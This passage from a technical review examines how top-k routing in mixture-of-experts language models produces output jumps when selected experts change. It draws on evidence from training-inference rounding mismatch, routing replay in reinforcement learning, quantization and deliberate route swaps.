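If the weights are equal, V cancels, leaving the earlier formula. Otherwise, the output jumps even if the two experts compute the same thing.

In the four-expert layer, suppose C has a score of 0.50 and a bias of 0.50, while the other experts have no bias. B and C tie for selection at 1.00. If C replaces B, the gate weight of the last selected expert falls from 0.27 to 0.18, and A's rises from 0.73 to 0.82. If the experts' outputs are at right angles, the jump is 0.34, slightly less than before. If B and C have identical outputs, the jump is 0.12; without the bias it would be zero.

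The derivation does not depend on the softmax, so the expression above also holds for DeepSeek-V3, which passes each score through a sigmoid and divides by the sum over the selected experts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers this scheme. With k = 1 there are no other selected experts, so both weights are one, and the bias affects where the jump occurs but not its size.

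### Cells, walls and corners

Together, the boundaries of all the pairs divide the router's input space into regions. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues call each region a cell (*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, ICML, 2026). A cell contains all inputs for which the router selects a given set of k experts. It has flat sides, and the layer's output varies continuously inside it if the experts are continuous. If no expert vector is a combination of the others, every possible set of k experts has a cell.

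The output can jump only where a selected expert ties with an unselected one. Tran Huu and colleagues classify these discontinuities by order. At an order-n discontinuity, n + 1 experts share the score at the selection threshold. In the four-expert example, a tie between B and C has order 1, and a tie among B, C and D has order 2.

Each additional expert in a tie adds one equation that the input must satisfy, which lowers the dimension of the set of tied inputs by one. In a three-dimensional input space, order-1 ties form walls, order-2 ties form the edges where walls meet, and order-3 ties form corners. These sets have no volume, so a randomly chosen input has zero probability of lying exactly on one, and the volume near them is a more useful measure.

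Tran Huu and colleagues therefore count all points within a small distance ε of an order-n tie, inside a ball of radius R. To lie near such a tie, a point must be close to it in n separate directions, each of which contributes a factor of ε. The remaining D − n directions, where D is the dimension of the input, each contribute a factor of R. The ratio of the volume near order-n ties to the volume near order-m ties is thus

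constant × (ε/R)^(n − m)

apart from a correction that vanishes as R grows. If ε/R is one millionth, moving up one order multiplies the volume by the constant and divides it by a million. Simple pairwise ties therefore dominate for small enough ε.

How small ε must be depends on the constant, which can be large in a wide model. In 2,048 dimensions, the geometric part of the constant for order 2 against order 1 is about 28. The rest depends on how many triples of experts can tie at the threshold compared with pairs. A layer with 64 experts has 41,664 possible triples and 2,016 possible pairs. The volumes also weight every point in the ball equally, but inputs from real text may cluster in some regions and leave others empty.

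A simpler argument gives a similar result for a single edit. If the edit moves u along a straight line, each score changes at a constant rate, so each pair of experts ties at most once. Two swaps happen at exactly the same point only by coincidence, so a growing edit normally replaces experts one at a time. A large edit can replace several experts at one layer, and its effect is then the sum of several single swaps and the continuous changes between them.

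### The chance that a random path has left its cell

To estimate how easily a disturbance changes the selected set, Tran Huu and colleagues let the input follow Brownian motion, a continuous random path with no preferred drift. The input starts inside a cell and obeys dx_t = σ dB_t, where the matrix σ sets the amount of noise in each direction. The distance to the nearest wall, measured in units of this noise, is

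r_min = min (s_i − s_j)/‖σᵀ(e_i − e_j)‖

where the minimum is over all selected i and unselected j, with scores taken at the start. The chance that the path has left its cell at least once by time t is at least

2(1 − Φ(r_min/√t))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The proof considers one wall at a time. The score difference between i and j is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so it follows a one-dimensional Brownian motion starting at s_i − s_j. The input reaches the wall when this difference hits zero. By the reflection principle, the probability of hitting zero by time t is exactly twice the probability of being below zero at time t. Reaching any one wall is enough to leave the cell, so the chance of leaving is at least the chance of reaching the wall with the smallest normalised distance. The formula is therefore a lower bound.

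Let σ be the identity matrix, so that √t is the typical displacement in any one direction. The bound is 5% when √t is half r_min, 32% when the two are equal, 62% when √t is twice r_min, and 92% when it is ten times r_min. The bound approaches one as t grows, so the path eventually leaves its cell, and with probability one it leaves through an order-1 tie. To leave through an order-2 tie, two independent score differences would have to reach zero at the same moment, and a two-dimensional Brownian path almost never hits a point chosen in advance.

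An edit moves the input once, so only the input's final position matters, whereas this path may leave its cell and return. For a single random displacement with the same variance, the chance of ending beyond the nearest wall is 1 − Φ(r_min/√t), half the bound above.

Whether an edit reaches the tie depends on its direction as well as its length. If e_B − e_C has length 1 in the four-expert example, an edit of length 0.02 in the right direction is enough. A random edit in 2,048 dimensions typically moves only about 1/45 of its length along any given direction, so it would need a length of about 0.9 to move 0.02 along that one. Tran Huu and colleagues initially include a drift term in their model of the disturbance, which could represent a deliberate push, but their proofs leave it out. They acknowledge that adversarial or structured perturbations may behave differently from random ones.

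The proofs also assume affine scores (a linear map plus a constant), fewer experts than input dimensions, and linearly independent expert vectors. An ordinary router's scores are affine in its own input u, but not in an edit made several layers earlier, because that edit reaches u through normalisation, attention and other experts. The theorems also don't establish how far real tokens in a trained model lie from their nearest routing boundary, or how large the jumps are.

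Tran Huu and colleagues demonstrated large jumps in a small image classifier with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They sampled thousands of random inputs, picked boundaries where the output changed sharply, and tracked the output along a line through each one. The gap between the outputs on either side stayed well above zero as the step across the boundary shrank, and it disappeared when they used a smoothed router with the same weights. Because they chose boundaries with large jumps, their plots show that such jumps exist in a trained layer, but not how common they are.

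### Continuous on average

A jump at individual inputs is compatible with a smooth average over many inputs. He and colleagues studied how much the gate weights change when a router's parameters θ change slightly to θ′. They assume that near-ties are rare: the probability that an input lies within distance t of any given flat boundary is at most a constant times t. They also require the vectors of any two experts to differ by at least r. The root-mean-square change in the gate weights over all inputs is then at most

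C(‖θ − θ′‖/r)^(1/2)

where C depends on k, the number of experts and the input dimension. The bound goes to zero as the change in parameters does, so the map from parameters to gate weights is continuous in this averaged sense.

The bound scales with the square root of the router change because some inputs switch experts. A small change in the router slightly moves the boundaries between expert selections, and the selected set changes only for inputs in the thin band between a boundary's old and new positions. The share of inputs in that band is proportional to the size of the router change. For these inputs, the gate weights jump by an amount that does not shrink with the router change, so the mean squared change in gate weights is also proportional to the router change. Taking the root gives the exponent of 1/2, so making the router change 100 times smaller reduces the bound by a factor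 of 10.

He and colleagues change the router rather than its input, but their result also applies to activation edits that add the same δu to every input. Such an edit shifts expert n's score by the constant δu · e_n, which is equivalent to changing the score's constant term. Under the same assumptions, a small shift therefore has a small average effect on the gate weights.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs but fails for the worst input. If two layers have slightly different routing boundaries, their outputs differ by a full jump somewhere between those boundaries, however close together they are. He and colleagues show that this prevents any finite list of functions from closely approximating every top-k layer of a given size at all inputs, even when each expert outputs only a constant. A finite list is enough for a softmax that runs all the experts.

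The boundary mass, named by Rastegar (2026) in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, connects the two descriptions. At width w, it is the probability that an input's routing margin is at most w. Rastegar defines it for top-1 routing, but the definition carries over to larger k. With two experts and small w, the boundary mass is roughly proportional to w and to the density of inputs along the wall.

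The half-margin condition and the boundary mass together limit how many tokens an edit can reroute. If an edit moves every score by less than c, it can change the selected set only for tokens with a margin below 2c. Suppose that 5% of tokens have margins below 0.02 and that a typical jump is 0.38, as in the worked example. An edit that moves every score by less than 0.01 then reroutes at most 5% of tokens at that layer, and the jumps add at most 0.019 to the average change in output. The effect may therefore look small and smooth when averaged over a million tokens, even though patching a single prompt may hit a token whose output jumps by 0.38.

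These theorems assume that near-ties are rare enough in a trained model, which can only be checked by measurement. Small flip rates also add up across layers. If 1% of tokens flip at each of 48 layers, and flips at different layers are independent, about 38% of tokens are routed differently in at least one layer.

### How one flip can cause another

Flips at different layers are unlikely to be independent, because the input to every later router includes the result of the first flip. Suppose an edit causes a flip at layer 10. The flip adds the vector g(E_j − E_i) to the stream, and the size of this vector depends on the two experts, not on the size of the edit. The vector changes the router's input at layer 11 and shifts every expert's score. If the shift reverses the order of a selected and an unselected expert, layer 11 also flips, without a second edit.

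In the worked example, an edit of length 0.022 is enough to swap B and C if e_B − e_C has length 1. Suppose the next layer's router has a margin of 0.1 between two experts, and the difference between their vectors also has length 1. The original edit can change that score difference by at most 0.022, so it cannot swap these experts directly. The jump caused by swapping B and C has length 0.38, and it will swap them if its cosine similarity with the direction that favors the lower-scoring expert is above 0.26.

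This calculation ignores normalisation, which shrinks the jump in the next router's input if the residual stream has a much larger norm than one layer's output. It also ignores attention, through which the flip can change the routes of later tokens that the edit didn't directly change.

Yu and colleagues give an exact way to separate the effect of rerouting from the rest. They studied what happens when a cheaper module replaces part of a network, but the same identity applies to an edit. The change in loss is the sum of two differences:

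[loss(edited, old route) − loss(original, old route)] + [loss(edited, new route) − loss(edited, old route)]

An experiment with fixed routing measures the first bracket, and one with free routing measures the whole sum. The second bracket, which Yu and colleagues call the reallocation term, can be positive or negative, because the experts the router now selects may worsen the damage or partly repair it. A cascade appears only in this term, so an experiment with fixed routing cannot detect it.

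The nearest experimental support comes from Labzin and colleagues, who replaced the inputs of several consecutive routers with predictions made from an earlier layer. In Phi-tiny-MoE, doing this to eight routers raised the loss by 0.25, and doing it to ten raised it by 0.30. Longer runs generally raised the loss more across the blocks they tested. Each router's input had its own prediction error, so these results show that errors accumulate over depth, but they don't show that one flip caused the next.

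Most cascades end after a few layers if each flip causes fewer than one further flip on average. If the average is above one, the number of flips tends to rise through the remaining layers. Large margins make a cascade more likely to end early, as would later layers that cancel part of the jump, much as some dense models shrink an added vector. Only flip rates measured in trained models, such as the rates of flips caused by rounding errors, can show which outcome is typical.

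## Evidence from rounding errors in running systems

### The same weights in two programs

Whether a cascade of flips dies out depends on how often routes flip in trained models. Researchers can measure this rate during reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers to problems, a checker scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers use two programs for this. An inference engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, generates the answers quickly. A training engine, such as Megatron, then processes the same text to compute each token's probability and the derivatives for the weight update.

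Both programs load the same weights, but their results differ slightly because they add numbers in different orders and computers round every number to a limited precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Even a single program may change its order when it processes a different number of texts at once. Engineers call the resulting disagreement training-inference mismatch.

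The mismatch acts like a very small edit to every activation, so comparing the two engines is a natural experiment on how edits spread. Unlike a researcher's edit, rounding errors enter at every layer and in no chosen direction. Flip rates from rounding errors therefore indicate how close real tokens lie to routing boundaries, but they don't predict how many routes a particular edit will change, because that also depends on the edit's direction.

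### How often routes differ

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurement in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the same text through Megatron and compared the routes. About 10% of router decisions differed, counting the choice of experts for one token at one layer as one decision. For 94% of tokens, the choice differed in at least one of the 48 layers.

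If each of the 48 layers flipped independently with a probability of 10%, only 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6%, of tokens would keep their whole route, but 6% did. Rounding in the reported figures can't explain this gap, since independent flips would leave 6% of tokens unchanged only if the rate per layer were about 5.7%. If the layers were independent but had different rates with the same average, even fewer tokens would have no flips. Flips must therefore cluster, so that some tokens have many and others have few or none.

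A cascade would produce clustering, but so would differences in flip rate between tokens. Suppose that half of all tokens flip at 4% of layers and the other half at 16%, with every layer independent. The average rate is still 10%, and 93% of tokens have at least one flip, which is close to the observed figure. Tokens could differ this way because some have smaller routing margins or receive larger errors from earlier in the text.

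Rounding errors can change routes because many routing margins are small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the median routing margin in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B is between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and text, and that 62% to 79% of decisions have a margin below 0.1. If margins below the median are spread evenly, typical changes of a few hundredths in the score gap can produce a flip rate of 10%. BF16 is about this coarse for numbers between 8 and 16, which it can represent only in steps of 0.0625. The half-margin condition therefore guarantees an unchanged route for most decisions in these two models only if an edit moves the scores very little.

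### Replaying the recorded routes

A flip matters only if it changes the output. Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to each of about 20 million generated tokens. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, by averaging r − 1 − ln r over all tokens, where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. The divergence was 1.5 × 10⁻³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. If all the differences were small, these values would correspond to typical differences in probability of about 5.5% and 3.6%. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

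This comparison doesn't isolate routing, because the two models also differ in size and training. To isolate it, Ma and colleagues developed Rollout Routing Replay (a rollout is a generated answer). The inference engine records the experts it selects for every token at every layer, and the training engine uses those experts instead of selecting its own. The gate weights still come from the training engine's scores for those experts.

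Replay is a causal test because it changes only which experts run, while the weights, the text and the arithmetic of both engines stay the same. With replay, the divergence fell from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, so differences in routing accounted for about half of the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The remaining divergence was close to the dense model's level, and Ma and colleagues concluded that routing was the main reason for the MoE model's extra mismatch.

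The other half comes from differences that replay doesn't remove. *Stale but Stable* (2026) lists several, including the hidden states, the router scores and the outputs of later layers. An expert that both engines select can still receive a slightly different input and gate weight in each. Replay also fixes every layer and every token at once, so it gives the combined effect of all flips but doesn't show which ones mattered.

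Ma and colleagues repeated the test on three more MoE models. Moonlight, which isn't among the five models described earlier, has 64 experts per layer and scores them with a sigmoid instead of a softmax.

| Model | Divergence without replay (× 10⁻³) | Divergence with replay (× 10⁻³) | Tokens per million whose probability differs more than twofold, without replay | The same, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
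| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.37 | 0.70 | 254 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (fine-tuned) | 4.06 | 1.17 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (fine-tuned) | 1.03 | 0.50 | 98 | 1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 17 | 0.7 |

Replay cut the divergence by about half in three of the models and by 71% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It cut the number of large differences by a factor of 10 to 90. Flips therefore account for only part of the typical difference between the engines but nearly all of the large differences, as the theory of jumps predicts.

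In the table, divergence without replay varies by a factor of 11 among the four MoE models, and Moonlight's is lower than that of the dense Qwen3-8B. The effect of replay within one model is therefore much stronger evidence about routing than the gap between an MoE model and a dense one.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports a similar result from training a much larger MoE model, with hundreds of billions of parameters. Discrepancies between the engines became pronounced after the router, and replay reduced the discrepancy in log probabilities from the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴.

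### Positions where no route flipped

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 24 layers and selects four experts in each, with the dense Qwen1.5-14B. At 6,000 sampled text positions per model, it compared the two engines' scores for the most likely next tokens, about 1.5 million pairs for each model. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.336 in the MoE model and 0.079 in the dense one. Differences exceeded 0.5 in 9.9% of pairs for the MoE model and 0.003% for the dense one.

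The engines selected different experts at an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers per position. If these flips were independent across layers, 1.8% of positions would have none. The observed share was 8.0%, so flips cluster in this model too.

Positions with more flips had larger differences, with the standard deviation rising from 0.240 at positions with no flip to 0.457 at positions with seven or more. This trend alone doesn't show that the flips caused the differences, because a larger error carried over from earlier in the text tends to produce both more flips and a larger change in the output at that position.

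The value of 0.240 at positions with no flip, where both engines used the same experts at every layer, is still about three times the dense model's. The variance at these positions is about half the MoE model's overall variance and nine times the dense model's, so flips at the current position can't explain the whole gap between the models.

Flips at earlier tokens are a possible cause, since attention carries their effects to later tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues could not isolate this effect because only 0.25% of tokens followed text with no recorded flips. The replay experiment supports it indirectly, since replay also fixes the routes of earlier tokens and brought the divergence of Qwen3-30B-A3B close to the dense level. But that experiment used a different model and measure, and the dense and MoE versions of Qwen1.5 may differ in their sensitivity to rounding for reasons unrelated to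 routing.

The same work shows how the choice of measure can hide a flip. Let p be the training engine's probability for a token, and let ε be the difference between the two engines' log-odds for it. The ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's is then exactly

p + (1 − p)e^ε

If ε is 1, the ratio is 2.5 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. In the MoE model, the spread of ε varied by less than a factor of two between uncertain and confident predictions. Rounding errors thus disturbed the log-odds of both by about the same amount, but barely changed the probabilities of the confident ones. A researcher who measures an edit only by its effect on probabilities may miss a disturbance that is visible in the logits.

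Jin, Wang and colleagues point out in *Router Drift Control* (2026) that even comparing logits can fail to reveal a flip between experts that compute the same thing. In that case, only a record of the selected experts can distinguish the two routes.

### Training collapse

Small differences between the engines can build up over a training run, because each updated model generates the next batch of text. The optimiser treats the probabilities it computes as those that produced the text, and a flip makes this less accurate. A flip also sends the update to the wrong weights. In an example from RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), the inference engine selects experts 2 and 7 for a token, and the training engine selects experts 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which contributed nothing to the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

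Ma and colleagues trained several models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Every run in the table collapsed unless it used replay.

| Starting model | Task | Weight updates per batch | Collapse without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | Mathematics | 8 | Step 120 | None by step 180 |
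| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | Mathematics | 1 | Step 60 | None by step 180 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | Mathematics | 1 | Step 105 | None by step 180 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning-tuned | Mathematics | 1 | Step 40 | None by step 180 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Software engineering | 1 | Step 90 | None by step 180 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reasoning-tuned | Mathematics | 1 | Step 100 | None by step 250 |

In the run that collapsed at step 60, the two engines eventually disagreed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues also tried freezing the router's weights, but the base model still collapsed at about step 120. A frozen router can still select different experts because its input changes when other weights change.

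Like replay, truncated importance sampling can help prevent collapse, but it leaves the routes alone and reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, up to a limit. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it kept the base model stable through step 180 and delayed the instruction-tuned model's collapse from step 60 to step 105. Flips contribute to collapse, but the harm also depends on how the training algorithm handles the mismatch.

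Reports from other training systems are mixed. ZAYA1-8B selects a single expert per layer, so a flip replaces all of that layer's routed computation. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), replay allowed high learning rates that had been unstable. Some mismatch remained, however, and the engineers also had to run certain operations at higher precision. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in two systems, with and without replay in each. Replay reduced the mismatch in log probabilities by about 38%, but all four runs followed the same reward curve, which suggests that a mismatch can measurably affect the output without affecting learning.

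Jin and colleagues tested a larger disturbance, using 8-bit numbers in their inference engine and BF16 in their training engine. In some runs, the text also came from an older version of the weights, and training without any correction collapsed after about 100 steps. Replay prevented the collapse, but accuracy declined late in training. They argue that replay biases the updates because an expert that the current router would select receives no update if the older route did not include it. RadixArk also expects replay to have limited effect when the text comes from older weights, and left it off in a reference run with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2.

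### Route changes after a weight update

A weight update is closer to a deliberate edit than rounding is, because it changes the weights to serve a goal. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after a single update, about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base selected for the same text were different.

This figure is the share of selected experts that were replaced, whereas the 10% that Ma and colleagues found is the share of routing decisions that differed at all. Qwen3 selects eight experts per token at each layer, so replacing 10% of them means an average of 0.8 replacements. If each differing decision in Ma and colleagues' measurement swapped one expert, the average there was 0.1, and one weight update replaced about eight times as many experts as rounding did.

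Other measurements of the same base model give a lower rate. In *PR2* (2026), 76.9% of routing decisions at the end of a GRPO run matched the stored routes exactly, and another 19.6% differed by one expert. If few decisions differed by more than two, between 3% and 4% of the selected experts had changed. The rate evidently depends on the training set-up, and neither figure predicts the effect of an edit to a single matrix.

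Zheng and colleagues first handled these changes by replaying stored routes, and then developed an algorithm, GSPO, that doesn't need replay. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately, so one flip can greatly change the weight that a token receives. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer,

(π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

where π(y) is the model's probability for the answer y and |y| is its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so positive and negative changes in log probability partly cancel. The method works for the same reason that a model with jumps at individual inputs can still be smooth on average.

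Zheng and colleagues state that GSPO resolves the instability caused by changing routes. GSPO remained stable in one of Ma and colleagues' settings, but in another, with the reasoning-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, it collapsed at step 90 while GRPO with replay did not. Averaging over an answer reduces the effect of flips on training but doesn't always make it harmless.

### Flips caused by quantization

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. This disturbs the activations far more than rounding differences between engines do. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) notes that influential early work on quantization reported how well the compressed model predicted text, but did not check whether its routers still selected the same experts.

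*What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the original. The highest-scoring expert changed for 31% of tokens, and the set of eight chosen experts changed for 87%. The router's own weights were identical in both versions, so every one of these changes, or flips, came from errors in the router's input. The flip rate for the highest-scoring expert varied between 22% and 40% across the 48 layers and wasn't concentrated in early or late ones. If each flip caused more than one further flip on average, the rate should rise with depth, so this pattern is evidence against runaway cascades. It doesn't rule out short ones, and quantization adds new errors at every layer, which makes the effect of any single flip hard to follow.

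High flip rates don't establish that flips cause most of the damage. *EAC-MoE* (2025) separated the effect of changed routes from that of rounded weights by swapping routes between versions of Mixtral-8x7B and an earlier DeepSeek model. A full-precision model predicted text significantly worse when it used the routes of its 3-bit version, and the 3-bit model improved when it used the original routes. Changed routes are therefore harmful even when the weights are intact.

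*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* used a stricter control than Rollout Routing Replay. It ran compressed versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B once with free routing and once with every router's scores replaced by those of the original model, which fixes the gate weights as well as the selected experts. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the damage from compression comes from changes in routing. At 8 bits, part of the routing share may come from exact ties between BF16 router scores.

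In theory, routing's share of the error should grow as the disturbance shrinks. If a small disturbance becomes ten times smaller, the squared error from smooth changes falls by a factor of 100, but the squared error from flips falls only by a factor of 10, because flips become rarer while each jump stays the same size. Shrinking an edit should therefore make linear predictions more reliable in an MoE model, but more slowly than in a dense one, with flips causing a growing share of the remaining error.

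A flip can also improve a prediction. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) used 4-bit storage for the keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens, while keeping the router at BF16. It compared four runs of each model to separate the damage that passed through routing from the damage that passed through the rest of the computation. The routing part was distinguishable from zero. Flips could be detected, but none of the tested predictors, which used information available while the model was running, did better than random selection at identifying which flips raised the loss and which lowered it. They therefore couldn't reliably show whether restoring the original experts would help. The experiments were at pilot scale, and other predictors might succeed.

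## Evidence from changing the route on purpose

Rounding and quantization change routes by accident, but they also disturb the rest of the computation. Researchers can instead change a route deliberately by choosing different experts to run, without changing any expert's weights. These experiments test how often a different route changes the output, and therefore how often a route flip would make a prediction about an edit wrong.

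### Trying other experts on the same token

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether trained routers pick good experts. They had four models solve hard problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For a given token and layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to each score and selected the top k. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing experts one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(s_n). They drew 32 alternative routes this way, each using as many experts as the original and therefore the same amount of computation. For each route, they recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

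This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the median routing margin in Qwen3-30B-A3B is below 0.1. So the alternative routes probably replace several experts at once, a larger change than a typical flip caused by rounding.

Yoon and colleagues called a token confident if its average probability over the alternative routes was above 90%, ambiguous if it was between 50% and 90%, and fragile if it was at most 50%. The table gives the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the change cannot affect any later router or attention head.

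| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best of 33 routes | How often the router's choice is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For almost four fifths of tokens, the choice of route barely changes their probability. For fragile tokens, another route that uses the same amount of compute raises it by 20 percentage points on average. This increase is 12 points in GPT-OSS-20B, 21 in OLMoE and 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where fragile tokens make up 12% to 15% of the total. In Qwen3, the increase is smaller at earlier layers, at 11 points in the first and 13 in the middle.

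These gaps overstate how badly the routers choose, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best route after seeing the next token. Even if routes differed only by chance, the best of 32 would beat a typical one by about two standard deviations. A gap of 20 points therefore suggests that the probability of a fragile token typically varies by about 10 points from route to route. A route picked at random from the 33 would be the best 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. Qwen3's router picks the best route for 0.8% of fragile tokens and a top-ten route for 37%, as expected if its choice usually lies near the middle of the range. The route matters for these tokens, but the router does about as well as a random draw from its own high-scoring experts. OLMoE's router does better, picking a top-ten route for 59% of fragile tokens.

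### Why training never scores the other routes

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the way routers learn. Let C be the loss on the next token and v the output of the MoE layer. The derivative of the loss with respect to expert j's score is

∂C/∂s_j = g_j ∇C · (E_j(u) − v) if expert j runs, and 0 otherwise

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Training raises the score of a selected expert when moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. It has no such information about an unselected expert, because the model never computes that expert's output. In OLMoE, whose softmax covers all the experts, an unselected expert's score does have a derivative, but it depends only on the outputs of the experts that ran.

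Most developers also add a load-balancing term, which penalizes sending too many tokens to the same few experts. A common version is proportional to Σ f_n p_n, where f_n is the share of selections that go to expert n in a batch and p_n is its average router probability. This can push tokens towards underused experts, but it doesn't measure which tokens would benefit. Tokens do take other routes as the router's scores drift during training, but two routes are never compared for the same token at the same step.

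If better routes exist inside a trained model, retraining a router alone should improve the model. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last router, which holds about 0.001% of the model's parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used about 2,000 correct solutions to MATH problems as training data. For each token with a loss above 0.1, they sampled alternative routes and trained the router to prefer the best one if it beat the current choice. They then measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

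The retrained models scored slightly higher at most values of K. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and treat them as evidence only that changing the router can fix some errors. When they applied Qwen3's new router to text from the original model, it chose the best of 33 routes for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability over all tokens rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%, so the update closed very little of the gap between the router's choices and the best routes in hindsight.

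### Swapping router scores between solutions

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) replaced a model's router scores on one mathematical solution with scores recorded on another. It used 290 pairs of solutions that are identical up to some step, where one continues correctly and the other makes its first error. Nine MoE models classified that step as correct or incorrect. Each model selected experts and computed gate weights from the replacement scores by its usual rules, so both could change.

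Swapping the scores of a single layer at the last token changed the selected set in 35% of cases in OLMoE and 93% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the other models in between, but it rarely changed the verdict. Even when the single-layer swap covered every token of the step, it flipped only 0.5% to 2.6% of verdicts. Swapping the scores at all layers flipped 6% to 23%.

A large enough change to the router scores might flip verdicts whatever its direction. To control for size, Du and colleagues replaced the difference between the two sets of scores with a random vector of the same length, separately for each token and layer. The table compares the original difference with the random vector for five of the nine models.

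| Model | Expert set changed by a one-layer swap at the last token | Verdicts flipped by an all-layer swap | Verdicts flipped by a random change of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 16.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 35% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 22.9% | 10.5% |

Across all nine models, the random change produced 29% to 61% as many flips as the real swap. The direction of the change therefore matters, but a good part of the effect is a general response to disturbance. The control is imperfect because two score changes of equal length can replace different numbers of experts.

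Du and colleagues also tested whether the swapped scores transfer a judgement. Any disturbance that makes a model less certain brings its verdicts on the two solutions closer together, which can look like a transfer. To rule this out, they kept the judged solution fixed and compared the effect of swapping in router scores from a correct step of another problem with the effect of swapping in scores from an incorrect one. With one layer swapped, the effects were indistinguishable in every model. With all layers swapped, only GPT-OSS-20B showed a reliable difference. The same test on the residual stream at a single layer found a difference in eight of the nine models.

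Router scores contain information about correctness. A linear classifier using these scores ranked an erroneous step above a correct one 80% to 88% of the time. But finding that routing tracks a concept doesn't show that changing the route will change how the model handles that concept.

### How far a change of route moves the output

Routes also change when the prompt does. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. If u and g_n are the layer's input and gate weights without the example, and u′ and g′_n those with it, the change in the combined output of the routed experts is exactly

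Σ (g′_n − g_n) E_n(u) + Σ g′_n (E_n(u′) − E_n(u))

The first sum is the routing term. It covers swapped experts as well as changes in the weights of experts that stay selected. The second is the content term, which has a counterpart in a dense model.

In seven models, the routing term was 8.5% to 13.9% as long as the MoE layer's output and 1.9% to 6.1% as long as the residual stream. For comparison, a single swap at k = 8 can in theory move the layer's output by half its length. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the largest routing terms relative to the layer's output but the smallest relative to the stream, because its MoE layers add comparatively little to the stream.

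Caruzzo and colleagues measured the effect on predictions by adding the recorded routing terms at every MoE layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed the most likely next token at 3.1% to 4.0% of positions, 40% to 45% as many as the worked example itself changed. Random vectors of the same length changed 58% to 74% as many positions as the routing terms did. Direction mattered far more for the content term, which had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of a random vector, than for the routing term, which had 1.5 to 2.1 times the effect.

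Shared experts seem to keep routes stable. When Caruzzo and colleagues gradually removed the output of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's shared experts, the routes with and without the worked example differed more, and the routing term grew by 57%.

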